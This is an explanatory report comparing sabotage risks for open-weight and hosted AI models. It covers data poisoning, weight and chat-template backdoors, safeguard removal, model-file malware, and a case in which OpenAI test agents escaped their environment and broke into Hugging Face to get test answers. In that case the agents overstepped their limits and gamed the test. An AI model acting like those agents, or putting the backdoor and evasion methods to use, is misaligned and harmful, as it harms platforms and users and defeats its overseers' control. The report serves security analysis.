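# Deliberate sabotage of open-weight AI models compared with closed hosted services

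## What sabotage of an AI model is and where it can happen

Sabotage of an AI model is a deliberate, undisclosed change to the model, its training data or the package around it that makes the model work against its users. A saboteur might train a coding assistant to write insecure code whenever a particular phrase appears, or hide an instruction in a settings file that few people open. How easily someone can do this, and how easily others can notice, depends a good deal on whether users download the model as a file or call it as a service over the internet.

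### Weights, training and inference

The AI models behind chatbots consist mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Input text enters the first layer, each layer passes its result to the next, and output text comes out at the end. The weights often start out random, and a training program, rather than a person, repeatedly adjusts them to bring the output closer to the examples in the training data.

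Training a chatbot usually takes at least two stages. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on an enormous body of text, such as books, magazine articles and web pages. The weights come to encode which words tend to follow which and, in the process, much of what the text is about. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples, such as sample conversations. It gives the model its manner as an assistant and its tendency to refuse some requests. Inference is the use of the finished model to respond to questions. The weights produce the answers but no longer change.

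In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), the security engineer Eric Rescorla puts the cost of initial training in the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning an existing model costs far less, and the smallest models run on a laptop. As a result, many people can alter a capable model that only a few organisations could build from scratch.

They can do so if they have the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them for download, and anyone can then run the model on their own hardware or train it further. (Open-weight is a weaker term than open-source, which implies that the training procedure is public too.) The developer of a closed model keeps the weights secret. Customers use it through a hosted service, sending text to the provider's servers through an app or a programming interface and getting an answer back. A company can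 also offer an open-weight model as a hosted service, and that service doesn't show its customers the weights either.

### The path of a downloaded model

Many people can influence a downloadable model during its development, including some who may never have heard of it. Developers collect training data from the open web, so anyone who can publish or edit a page can place text where it may be collected. Data poisoning is the planting of material in training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden behaviour in models, stresses that data poisoning requires no access to the model itself. People who write or label the smaller fine-tuning datasets have a more direct route, and Cisco (2025) lists label tampering as a separate supply chain threat.

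An attacker can also sabotage the model's weights. Before publication, only the developer's staff or an intruder in the developer's systems can change them, but after publication anyone can change a copy. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) describes an attacker who downloads a harmless model that checks images for forbidden content, then has a commercial AI agent (a model that can use tools to run commands and edit files) directly rewrite some of the downloaded model's weights. This creates a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular condition, the trigger, is met. Here the trigger is a visual mark that lets an image past the filter. The attacker then publishes the altered model, perhaps under a name that differs from a well-known one by a single typo.

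A model's weights run alongside other files in the same package. These include settings and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model reads, and sometimes loading scripts or adapters (small add-on sets of weights). *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a malicious adapter can change a model's behaviour without altering the base weights. The package usually also includes a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports that poisoned templates passed a hub's security scan without a warning.

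A model hub is a site where people publish and download models; Hugging Face is the largest. The uploader can replace the files, and so can anyone who takes over the uploader's account or breaks into the hub. Downloaders could check where a file came from. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, looked for such checks in 1,156 program files that used models already flagged as unsafe, and found none in any of the recurring patterns of use. Developers who load flagged models most needed these checks, but they are not a representative sample of all developers.

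Many users run a quantised version of a model instead of the published weights. Quantising stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine. The result is often in GGUF, a single-file format that holds the weights, settings and chat template. Someone other than the developer or the user usually does the conversion, such as a volunteer or the operator of a download site. Whoever converts the model chooses the rounding method, the sample text that guides the rounding, and the template and metadata that go into the file.

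A developer's digital signature on the original weights does not cover any of this. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found none where an outsider could rebuild the file, bit for bit, from the recorded inputs. This is not evidence of tampering, because the format has no field for the build environment. When they supplied two missing details for four of the repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. But the result does mean that users mostly have to trust the converter. A signature from the converter would not help much, since a dishonest converter can validly sign a backdoored file.

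Finally, an intruder or a disloyal employee can swap or edit the model on the user's own machine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) argues that in long chains like this one, any single actor can introduce harmful behaviour, and it becomes hard to establish afterwards who was responsible.

### The path of a hosted model

Developers of closed models draw training data from the same web as developers of open-weight models, so an outsider with a poisoned page has roughly the same opportunity to sabotage either kind. After training, a single operator handles the closed model's fine-tuning, packaging, any quantisation and serving, and no stranger can upload a substitute to a public page. Only the operator's own staff and anyone who breaks in can alter the model at that stage.

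That list is much shorter, but still concerning. *AI Integrity* (2026), an analysis of hidden loyalties in models, names nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations as the main threats, and at least the first two could plausibly operate inside a large AI company.

The operator also controls everything around the weights: the system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation), the filters on inputs and outputs, and the code that decides which model answers which customer. These are the hosted counterpart of the package. A change to any of them can reach every customer at once, with no download. The operator doesn't need to change the model because, as Rescorla notes, it can pick out certain queries and answer them by a separate route.

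### What counts as sabotage

The definition at the start requires that the change be deliberate, be undisclosed, and work against the model's users. Each requirement excludes something that people often group with sabotage.

A user who removes the safeguards from their own copy of a model changes it deliberately, but knows about the change and wants it. The result is usually an abliterated model, an open-weight model whose weights someone has edited to remove its tendency to refuse requests. Many people want these models. An abliterated model may help its owner harm other people, which is serious, but is misuse rather than sabotage.

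Malware carried in a model file is a different attack from sabotage of the model itself, though both target the person who uses the file. Some older file formats can contain program code that runs as soon as the file loads, and that code can steal passwords even if the model is never used. Microsoft distinguishes tampering with code, which ordinary malware scanning can address, from poisoning the weights, which leaves no malicious code to find. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) argues that the industry's safer file formats and scanners address what happens when a model loads but don't examine how it behaves afterwards.

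Published counts need careful interpretation. Nguyen and colleagues started from 16,977 flagged models on Hugging Face. The flags cover code that runs when a model is loaded, unsafe operations at run time and backdoors built into a model's structure, so the figure is not a count of sabotaged models.

Accidental faults are the hardest to tell apart from sabotage, because the user sees only bad output. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 builds from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Seven of them solved at most six of 164 programming tasks while still producing text at normal speed, a result that a saboteur might aim for. But Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and the rebuilt weights exactly matched those in the distributed files, so nobody had corrupted them. For one of the models, adding a calibration step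 that the library's builds lacked raised the score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks at three levels of precision. An earlier version of the study had called these files defective conversions, so even a careful investigator can get the cause wrong at first.

The definition of sabotage has to apply to each change made to a model, not to the file as a whole. Suppose someone publishes an abliterated model, says on its page that it no longer refuses requests, and also plants a trigger that makes it write insecure code. The trigger is sabotage because it is undisclosed and works against users, but the abliteration is not, since the page discloses it and users came for it. Disclosing the abliteration does not excuse the trigger and, if anything, helps the attacker, because users of an edited model expect some odd behaviour and have an innocent explanation ready.

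A developer can train a model to give a fixed reply to a secret phrase, as a fingerprint for recognising stolen copies. This is technically a backdoor, and the developer may not disclose it, but it is not sabotage because it does the user no harm.

Other writers use the word differently. *AI Integrity* uses "model sabotage" only for attacks that degrade a model, and "model subversion" for hidden malicious behaviour. The definition above covers both. In much of the AI safety literature, including *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), sabotage is something a model does to the organisation that runs it. The cases that follow concern what people do to models.

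### Five questions for every case

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage of the life cycle at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For a comparison of open and hosted models the consequences matter as much as the attack, so the questions here are slightly different:

1. Who could do it? The answer may be anyone with a website, a volunteer converter, or only a handful of employees.
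2. Who is exposed? It may be everyone who downloads a file, all the customers of a service, or one chosen customer. The stakes rise with agents, to which users hand their files and passwords.
3. Can anyone detect it, and with what access? Some methods need the model's files, which customers of a closed service do not have.
4. Can anyone repair it? In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its hosted model GPT-4o that flattered users to excess, and it went back to the previous version. As Casper and colleagues observe, it could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, because the copies were already out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* adds that a developer can still halt downloads, which slows the spread.
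5. How does it spread? An open model has derivatives, which other people make from it by fine-tuning, merging, compression or editing, and a hidden behaviour may survive into them.

Some of the cases are incidents and some are experiments. The fake OpenAI repository and the break-in at Hugging Face were incidents that affected real organisations. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok also count as incidents because both were in public use, although in those cases the tampering is suspected and the intent is disputed. The work on chat templates, backdoored coding models, poisoned web pages, Microsoft's scanner and retraining on clean data is experimental. Such experiments can show that an attack or a defence works under stated conditions, but they provide very little evidence of how often anyone tries it.

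### Rescorla's comparison

Rescorla argues that a hosted model is riskier than an open-weight one if the provider is malicious, even though fewer parties could sabotage the hosted model. Customers cannot see inside a hosted model, and the provider can change its behaviour at will, including for particular users. A customer who tests the service therefore learns little about how it will behave later, and nothing about how it behaves for other customers.

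As long as the user of a local copy keeps the same file, its weights are the same for every test, and the supplier cannot single that user out after delivery. Rescorla does not claim that this makes the model safe, since nobody can practically inspect the weights to see whether someone designed it to behave maliciously, and a model can pass its tests and still misbehave in use. His example is a coding model that writes insecure code only when it works for certain organisations. Ordinary models also write insecure code some of the time, so even a victim who found the flaw might mistake it for an ordinary error. Whether the model is local or hosted, the user ends up trusting whoever trained it, and Rescorla's remedy is to ensure that trustworthy developers supply both kinds.

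Apple and Meta run some of their AI on hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running. Rescorla argues that this does not let outsiders fully check a hosted service, because the proof does not show that a secret model answers correctly, and because someone with physical access to the machines can defeat most commercial versions of the technology.

The claim that local copies can be tested is also somewhat overstated. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models, an open-weight family, to favour a particular party under specific conditions. With realistic levels of access, auditors who could only ask questions and read the answers failed to tell these models from normal ones. Asking the models directly about their loyalty never revealed it, even when the auditors knew roughly what form it took.

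A defender who has the model's files, however, can do more than question the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared suspect models with the trusted model they were derived from and with a few clean fine-tunes of it. For every unit of text in the vocabulary, Khilar measured how unusually strongly the changes in the suspect model's early layers acted on it. The top-ranked unit was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, and the method did not require running the suspect model.

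This is a narrow exception to the rule that weights are unreadable. The models were tiny by current standards, and the method needs a trusted original for comparison. It also fails against an attacker who knows about it. When Khilar added the detection measure to the training as a penalty, the method no longer found the trigger, while the attack success rate (the share of triggered attempts in which the backdoor does what the attacker intended) stayed at 100%. Finding the trace is also not enough to remove the backdoor, since restoring all the weights that the method examines to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%.

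## Who runs open models and how copies spread

Many people who rely on an open-weight model rent access to it from a cloud company or use a product that someone else built on it, sometimes without knowing which model the product uses. Like customers of a closed service, they have no copy of the weights they depend on and cannot examine them.

### The users

Hobbyists are the hardest users to count. A model on a home computer needs no internet connection and, as WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* notes, its developer cannot see what anyone asks it. Download records give a rough idea of their number. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports from Hugging Face's download logs that one account, lmstudio-community, supplied 16.4% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The account publishes versions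 for LM Studio, a program that runs models on personal computers.

Firms often want to keep their data in house. In July 2026 Hugging Face needed to analyse traces of a break-in, but the leading hosted models refused to process real attack commands. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), the company instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own hardware. The company analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days and kept the sensitive data in house. Uren adds that Chinese open models are also cheaper, and that the UK AI Security Institute put the leading open-weight models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

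Researchers want the weights because a hosted service does not let them study a model's internals. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Governments can fine-tune an open model on local data and run it on domestic hardware. Hugging Face (2026) lists South Korea and Switzerland among the countries investing in this, and says South Korea chose five companies to build competitive national models. Hugging Face also reports 13 million users and verified accounts at over 30% of the Fortune 500, although a company with an account may not run an open model in production.

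Cloud companies run open models for people whose own machines are too small. Part of this market is visible through OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many hosted models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that in June 2025 two DeepSeek models handled up to 75.6% of the text that went through OpenRouter's leading open models.

Other companies build commercial products on open weights. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2. Cursor did not mention at launch that it had built the model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi and asked for an explanation. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the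 compute behind the final model came from the base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports his figure as a quarter of the pretraining, which is a different quantity.

Either way, the product began as Moonshot's weights. Cursor later published its method, which *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* summarises. Cursor further pre-trained Kimi's weights on a large body of code, then applied reinforcement learning (training by reward) in a simulated version of its own tools. It used the same method for Composer 2.5.

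Nothing in this episode suggests that anyone had tampered with Kimi. But the investor Tunguz says Cursor had over one million daily users at the launch. If Kimi had contained a backdoor that survived the extra training, those who used Composer 2 might have been exposed to it, even though they had not chosen Kimi and had no files to check.

### Shares of downloads, and what they measure

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 mainstream open language models. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen family had 942.1 million cumulative downloads on Hugging Face, nearly double the 476.0 million of Meta's Llama. Chinese models as a group overtook American ones in late July 2025. China also leads in other counts, but its share differs greatly between them.

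| Source | What it counts | China | United States | Individuals and online groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | Mainstream language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% | No separate figure |
| Longpre and colleagues | Models of all kinds created August 2024 to August 2025, by uploader | 17.1% | 15.8% | 57.6% |
| The Decoder | Downloads in 2025 of models in their first year, by origin | 44.2% | 27.9% | 21.1% |

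Most of the gap between the last two rows probably comes from how downloads are attributed. When a volunteer repackages a Qwen model, a count by uploader credits the downloads to the volunteer, while a count by origin credits them to Alibaba. Both counts are useful for assessing sabotage risk, since the volunteer and Alibaba each had a chance to change the file.

Companies' own download figures warrant more caution. Alibaba said its models passed 3 billion downloads in six months (Fortune, 2026). That is about 500 million a month, more than three times the 153.6 million that Lambert and Brand counted for Qwen on Hugging Face in February 2026. Growth may explain some of the difference, but Alibaba may also be counting more models or more sites.

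Hugging Face's public data counts any request for a model's files as a download, and much of the traffic comes from software, so even a careful count does not measure users. Longpre and colleagues cite vLLM, a program for serving models, whose automatic tests keep fetching a small, outdated model that hardly anyone uses. To reduce this effect, they count one download per user per day. Automated traffic inflates the counts for small models the most, and about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with under 10 billion parameters (individual weights).

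Download counts can also be much too low as a measure of use, because a cloud company can download a model once and then serve it to any number of customers. Xiaomi released its open model MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it accounted for 27.2% of the open-model text on OpenRouter without a matching rise in downloads. OpenRouter isn't a representative sample either, because its customers tend to use models that are hard to get elsewhere. So a download count can't be used to work out how many people a sabotaged model would reach.

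### From one release to many files

Developers usually leave quantisation to others. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* reports that in April 2026 Hugging Face held over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories. That is roughly ten files per repository, since the people who convert models commonly offer the same model at several levels of precision. GGUF made up about 89.5% of the quantised models on the site. The GGUF files contained only 3,130 distinct chat templates, so most converters evidently copy an existing template, including any faults in it.

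A few converters now supply a large share of downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that lmstudio-community and two similar groups supplied over 22% of downloads of recent models. On its own, lmstudio-community supplied 16.4%, more than DeepSeek's and Qwen's official accounts combined (14.2%).

Once an open model is released, other people fine-tune it, merge it with another, or build on a version that someone has already changed. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the resulting family trees across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One example is IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which had 18 direct descendants, 5 fine-tuned and 13 quantised. Only two of the fine-tuned models had descendants of their own. The whole family had 146 derivatives over five generations, so the 128 that were not direct descendants came from those two models.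 A saboteur who controlled one of them could have passed a change to many later versions while IBM's original stayed clean.

Granite's family is much smaller than Qwen's, though Qwen's total depends on which models are counted. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 including every model that uploaders had tagged as Qwen. By August the first figure had reached 151,448, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, and uploaders were adding 180 to 210 a day. Alibaba claimed over 300,000 that same month.

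Sometimes a derivative becomes as popular as the developer's own version. DeepSeek trained Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on answers from its own much larger R1 and published the result. In May 2026 that derivative had 24.7 million downloads, according to Lambert and Brand, and Alibaba's own chat version of the same size had 22.2 million. Anyone who used the DeepSeek release relied on both companies' training, and anyone who ran a GGUF copy also relied on whoever converted it.

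Family trees show only the parentage that uploaders declare. On Hugging Face, the uploader fills in the tag naming the base model, and a saboteur can leave it blank or name a different one. Composer 2 would not appear in such a tree, since Cursor offers it as a service. Laufer and colleagues found that about a third of models had no model card, the page that describes a model, and that derivatives tended to have shorter cards than their parents. Some derivatives had more permissive licences than the original terms allowed, which suggests that many uploaders take little care over what they declare.

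### The demand for models without safeguards

Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News. They are a small share of the site's more than two million models, and the count does not measure how much they are used. Abliterated models now outnumber those that lost their safeguards in other ways.

The edit suppresses a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies refusals, and is meant to leave its other abilities intact. It used to require an expert, but one free tool can now do it with two lines of instructions in as little as a few minutes.

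The evidence of what people do with these models is mostly anecdotal. WXXI News cites accounts on X that produced pornography, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives, and a cybercrime forum where users discussed scam calls. Security researchers and police also have uses for a model that will imitate an attacker. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the free tool, objects to a few companies deciding what a model may answer, and compares AI models to search engines.

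In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models to measure how easily safeguards can be removed. Eight attacks were forms of fine-tuning, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth altered the model's internal representations while it ran. For each pairing of model and attack, they ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. This limit excludes models that comply with every request but are no longer capable enough to give useful help.

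An automated judge scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied and were more specific and convincing. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it. Some had weak safeguards even before tampering, including one Mistral model that already scored 0.64.

Five of the 21 models were versions of the same Llama model trained to make its safeguards last, but this training did not help much. The most resistant version lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but before tampering it scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary version. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safeguards, so a volunteer who adapts a model for an innocent purpose may accidentally publish a less safe one.

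University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) describes the models as 21 of the most popular, which overstates their popularity, since five are research variants of one model. All 21 had at most 8 billion parameters, although a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.93 in a smaller follow-up. The study did not test abliteration itself or models that had never learned dangerous material. Still, it gives good reason to think that anyone who wants an open model without refusals can get one.

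Developers do not normally publish that version, so users have to edit the weights themselves or get a copy that someone else has edited. Even with an automatic tool, editing requires downloading the full-precision weights, finding a machine with enough memory to load them, and converting the result. Users can avoid this work by downloading a GGUF file that a stranger has already edited and converted.

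Users of abliterated models also lose the usual ways of checking a file. These models have no official publisher, and a comparison with the developer's original will always show a difference because the model was altered on purpose. Users can judge by little except popularity, and *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* notes that people already take high download counts as a sign of safety. An attacker can therefore distribute a backdoor or ordinary malware to people who expect altered files from strangers. Hubs could remove abliterated models, but some users would probably go to sites that scan files less carefully. Weidmann is already working to keep his tool available if that happens.

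### Concentration in hosted services

Longpre and colleagues cite research finding that closed models still account for 80% of AI usage and 95% of revenue, even though open models cost about a sixth as much to deploy. A handful of companies run the most popular closed models, so a saboteur inside one of them could reach far more people than someone who uploads a typical altered file. About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads each.

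However, downloads of open models are more concentrated than the number of files suggests. Hugging Face says that its top 200 models account for 49.6% of all downloads. Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for the 2,875 models that ranked in the top 200 in at least one week, which is probably the correct description. Those 2,875 models are still under 0.2% of the models on the site. An intruder who took over a leading developer's or converter's account could reach a large share of new downloaders, but people who already had the file would keep their old copy.

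The bigger difference is in repair. OpenAI could roll GPT-4o back for everyone at once, but when the developer of an open model publishes a corrected version, each person who converted, merged or fine-tuned the old one has to notice and redo the work. Many will have lost interest by then, since Hugging Face says engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average.

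## A fake OpenAI repository and a break-in at Hugging Face, 2026

People who download an open model usually rely on Hugging Face to provide the file that its developer published. In May 2026, someone exploited that trust by using a copy of an OpenAI model page to distribute a password stealer. Two months later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers.

### The fake Privacy Filter

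In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. Its official repository (a folder of files with its own page on the hub) is openai/privacy-filter. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found malware in another repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker had copied OpenAI's model page almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. Only the instructions differed, telling users to download the whole repository and run a script from it.

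The script first displayed fake training output so that it looked like an ordinary program for loading a model. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it on Windows without opening a window. Because the command was stored there, the attacker could replace it without changing the repository. The command led to a program that collected browser passwords, session cookies, cryptocurrency wallets, Discord data and screenshots, and sent them to the attacker. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without any message.

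The repository reached first place in Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. The evidence is stronger for the likes, because 657 of them came from accounts whose names followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a last name and digits. The evidence that the downloads were inflated is less direct, but a script could have made most of the file requests that Hugging Face counts as downloads, and the rate is hard to believe. It was more than six times that of DeepSeek's popular 32-billion-parameter derivative of Qwen, which averaged about 50,000 downloads a day between its release in January 2025 and May 2026.

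Only Windows users who ran the script were exposed, so the attack did not have 244,000 victims. HiddenLayer does not estimate how many users ran it. The repository's false popularity put it in front of real users and made it look safe.

HiddenLayer reported the repository to Hugging Face, which removed it. This prevented further infections from that page but didn't help people who had already run the script. HiddenLayer advised them to treat the computer as fully compromised and to wipe it instead of trying to clean it. They also had to use another device to replace every password and key stored on it. Even people who had never saved a password in their browser had to end their open sessions, because a stolen session cookie can let a thief into an account without the password or the second login step. Owners of cryptocurrency had to move it to a new wallet.

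HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script in six other repositories, which an account called anthfu had uploaded on 24 April. Five had names advertising GGUF conversions of popular models, including one described as uncensored. The Hacker News (2026) adds that one of the attacker's servers had also distributed a program connected to an earlier malware campaign on npm, a site for sharing JavaScript code. HiddenLayer calls the two campaigns "possibly linked", which seems about right given that the evidence is shared servers.

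By the definition used here, the fake Privacy Filter was malware distributed under a model's name. The same deception would work for a sabotaged model, with less risk to the attacker because there would be no malicious script for a security company to find.

A user could have avoided the fake repository by checking that the account was openai and not Open-OSS. But account names are not always reliable. Prompt Risk DB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* describes a researcher who registered an unverified organisation under a company's name. Employees of the company found the account, assumed it was official and joined. They could then have put their own models under an outsider's control.

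A victim can also download a sabotaged model from a correctly typed address. When someone deletes a Hugging Face account, another person may be able to register the same name, and programs that still use the old address then download whatever the new owner puts there. In 2025 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this against model catalogues run by Google and Microsoft.

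### Model files that run code

The fake Privacy Filter worked only if its victims started a script, but some model files can run malicious code as soon as they are loaded. Python developers have often saved weights with pickle, the language's built-in method for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the stored objects, and loading the file runs them. Those instructions can call other functions, including ones that run commands on the computer.

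Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* warns about this, and the company scans public repositories with its own tool and others from security companies, but scanners miss some unsafe files. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported finding two models on Hugging Face with malware that the site's scanner had not flagged, a find it called nullifAI. The attacker had compressed the files in an unusual way and put the malicious instructions near the start, so they ran before the damaged rest of the file caused an error. In an older survey of over 400,000 models, Protect AI, one of the companies that now scans for Hugging Face, found 3,354 that used functions that can run arbitrary code. Hugging Face's scanner at the time had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe.

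Hugging Face's safetensors format avoids the danger of malicious pickle files instead of trying to detect them. A safetensors file holds a short description of each block of weights, followed by the numbers themselves. The program that reads it copies the numbers into memory without executing anything in the file. However, the file can still hold backdoored weights, and the repository around it can still hold scripts. The attacker behind the fake Privacy Filter could have stored the weights in safetensors without making the attack less effective.

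Some models also need custom code from their repository to run. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to run this code only if the user explicitly allows it. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, describe several ways around this safeguard in Diffusers, a library for image, video and audio models with about seven million downloads a month. Diffusers checked for custom code before loading the model, so code that the check missed could still run if the loading stage recognised it. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513*, a public record of one group of these flaws, confirms that the code could run even when the user had refused permission.

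One of the flaws was that Diffusers fetched and checked the settings file, then fetched the rest of the repository in a separate request. Someone who controlled the repository could change it between the two requests, which were roughly 0.3 seconds apart in Zaban and Shani's tests. This would work poorly against a particular person, but the owner of a popular repository could repeatedly switch to a malicious version and back, and would catch some of the downloaders. Anyone who looked at the page afterwards would probably see the harmless version.

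Hugging Face released a fixed version, 0.38.0, six weeks after Zaban and Shani reported the problem, but it protects only users who install it. The pair also found a similar timing flaw in Transformers, the corresponding library for text models. Because of that flaw, people who have already agreed to run a repository's custom code might get different code from what they reviewed. Zaban and Shani do not describe any real attack that used these flaws.

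### What the scan totals count

By 1 April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues across 51,700 models, or about seven issues per affected model. If every model has its own repository, roughly one repository in 27 was affected. The figures don't show that all 51,700 models are malicious, because the total combines "unsafe" with "suspicious" issues, and a model can run code when it loads for innocent reasons.

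JFrog, another security company that scans models for Hugging Face, gives the example of a harmless test model that carried an "unsafe" label. According to its *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, JFrog's scanner first flags models that execute code while loading, and a second system then checks whether that code is malicious. JFrog also warns that a model can have Hugging Face's "dangerous" label without JFrog finding it malicious, or the reverse.

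The number of truly malicious models on the site is therefore uncertain. HiddenLayer identified seven malicious repositories and ReversingLabs identified two, but these confirmed cases are only a minimum. All of these totals concern code, so they exclude models with backdoors in their weights.

### The July break-in

Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026, before it knew who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models. OpenAI had been running a test called ExploitGym, in which agents must find and exploit flaws in software, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents escaped the closed test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might store the test's solutions, and broke in to get them.

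OpenAI's technical report of August describes how the agents broke in. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts had write access, meaning they could change files, and shared the credentials with other agents through an improvised message board. The next day an agent uploaded a dataset built to make Hugging Face's servers return some of their own secret keys when they processed it. Another flaw then let the agents run commands on those servers.

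By 13 July the agents had run commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets, taken full control of at least one underlying machine, and gained administrator-level access to a connected cluster. They had also downloaded four private code repositories. That day they changed one of Hugging Face's private source-code repositories and opened a draft request to merge the change. Nobody merged or released it, but this was probably the closest they came to tampering with something Hugging Face distributes.

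Neither company reports that the agents altered a public model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications hosted on the site), and had verified its published software packages and container images as clean. It did not explain how the company had checked either group. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, is firmer. Its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), states that the agents accessed five customer datasets apparently connected with the test, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

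OpenAI describes agents that used public dataset repositories on Hugging Face to pass commands to the servers they had taken over and to store private data they had copied. One agent repurposed an existing public dataset repository for this. The agents therefore did add files to public datasets, though Hugging Face may not have regarded those additions as tampering. OpenAI does not say who owned the repositories, and it does not report that the agents changed any data other people were using.

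The independent review does not settle the matter, because it did not audit Hugging Face's files. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied how the agents behaved and cooperated. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July.

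Some of the activity took place in May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts by 13 May and used them to send oddly formatted files to the site. Researchers who reviewed his evidence thought the agents were probing for weaknesses but saw no sign that they got in. OpenAI's report adds that on 26 May agents used exposed user credentials to create a repository and a small web application on the site. Hugging Face's reconstruction covers 9 to 13 July, so its assurances about the break-in may not cover the activity in May.

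It seems unlikely on this evidence that the agents altered a public model, although the evidence comes mostly from Hugging Face itself. They also had no reason to do so. They wanted the answers to a test and, according to OpenAI, focused on that narrow goal to an extreme degree. Even if they left public models alone, that does not show the models were well protected. OpenAI did not state in its account of the intrusion whether the stolen server credentials would have let someone overwrite another user's model, but the 14 user accounts had write access from the start.

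### A silent change to a popular model

To sabotage a popular model, an intruder with similar access would have needed only one stolen account with write access to the model's repository. A new version uploaded from that account would have looked like a routine update from the owner. Weights in safetensors format could not have contained malware, but they could have contained a backdoor, as in the coding models described in a later section. The intruder could also have hidden instructions elsewhere in the package, as in the Mir2k files discussed in the next section.

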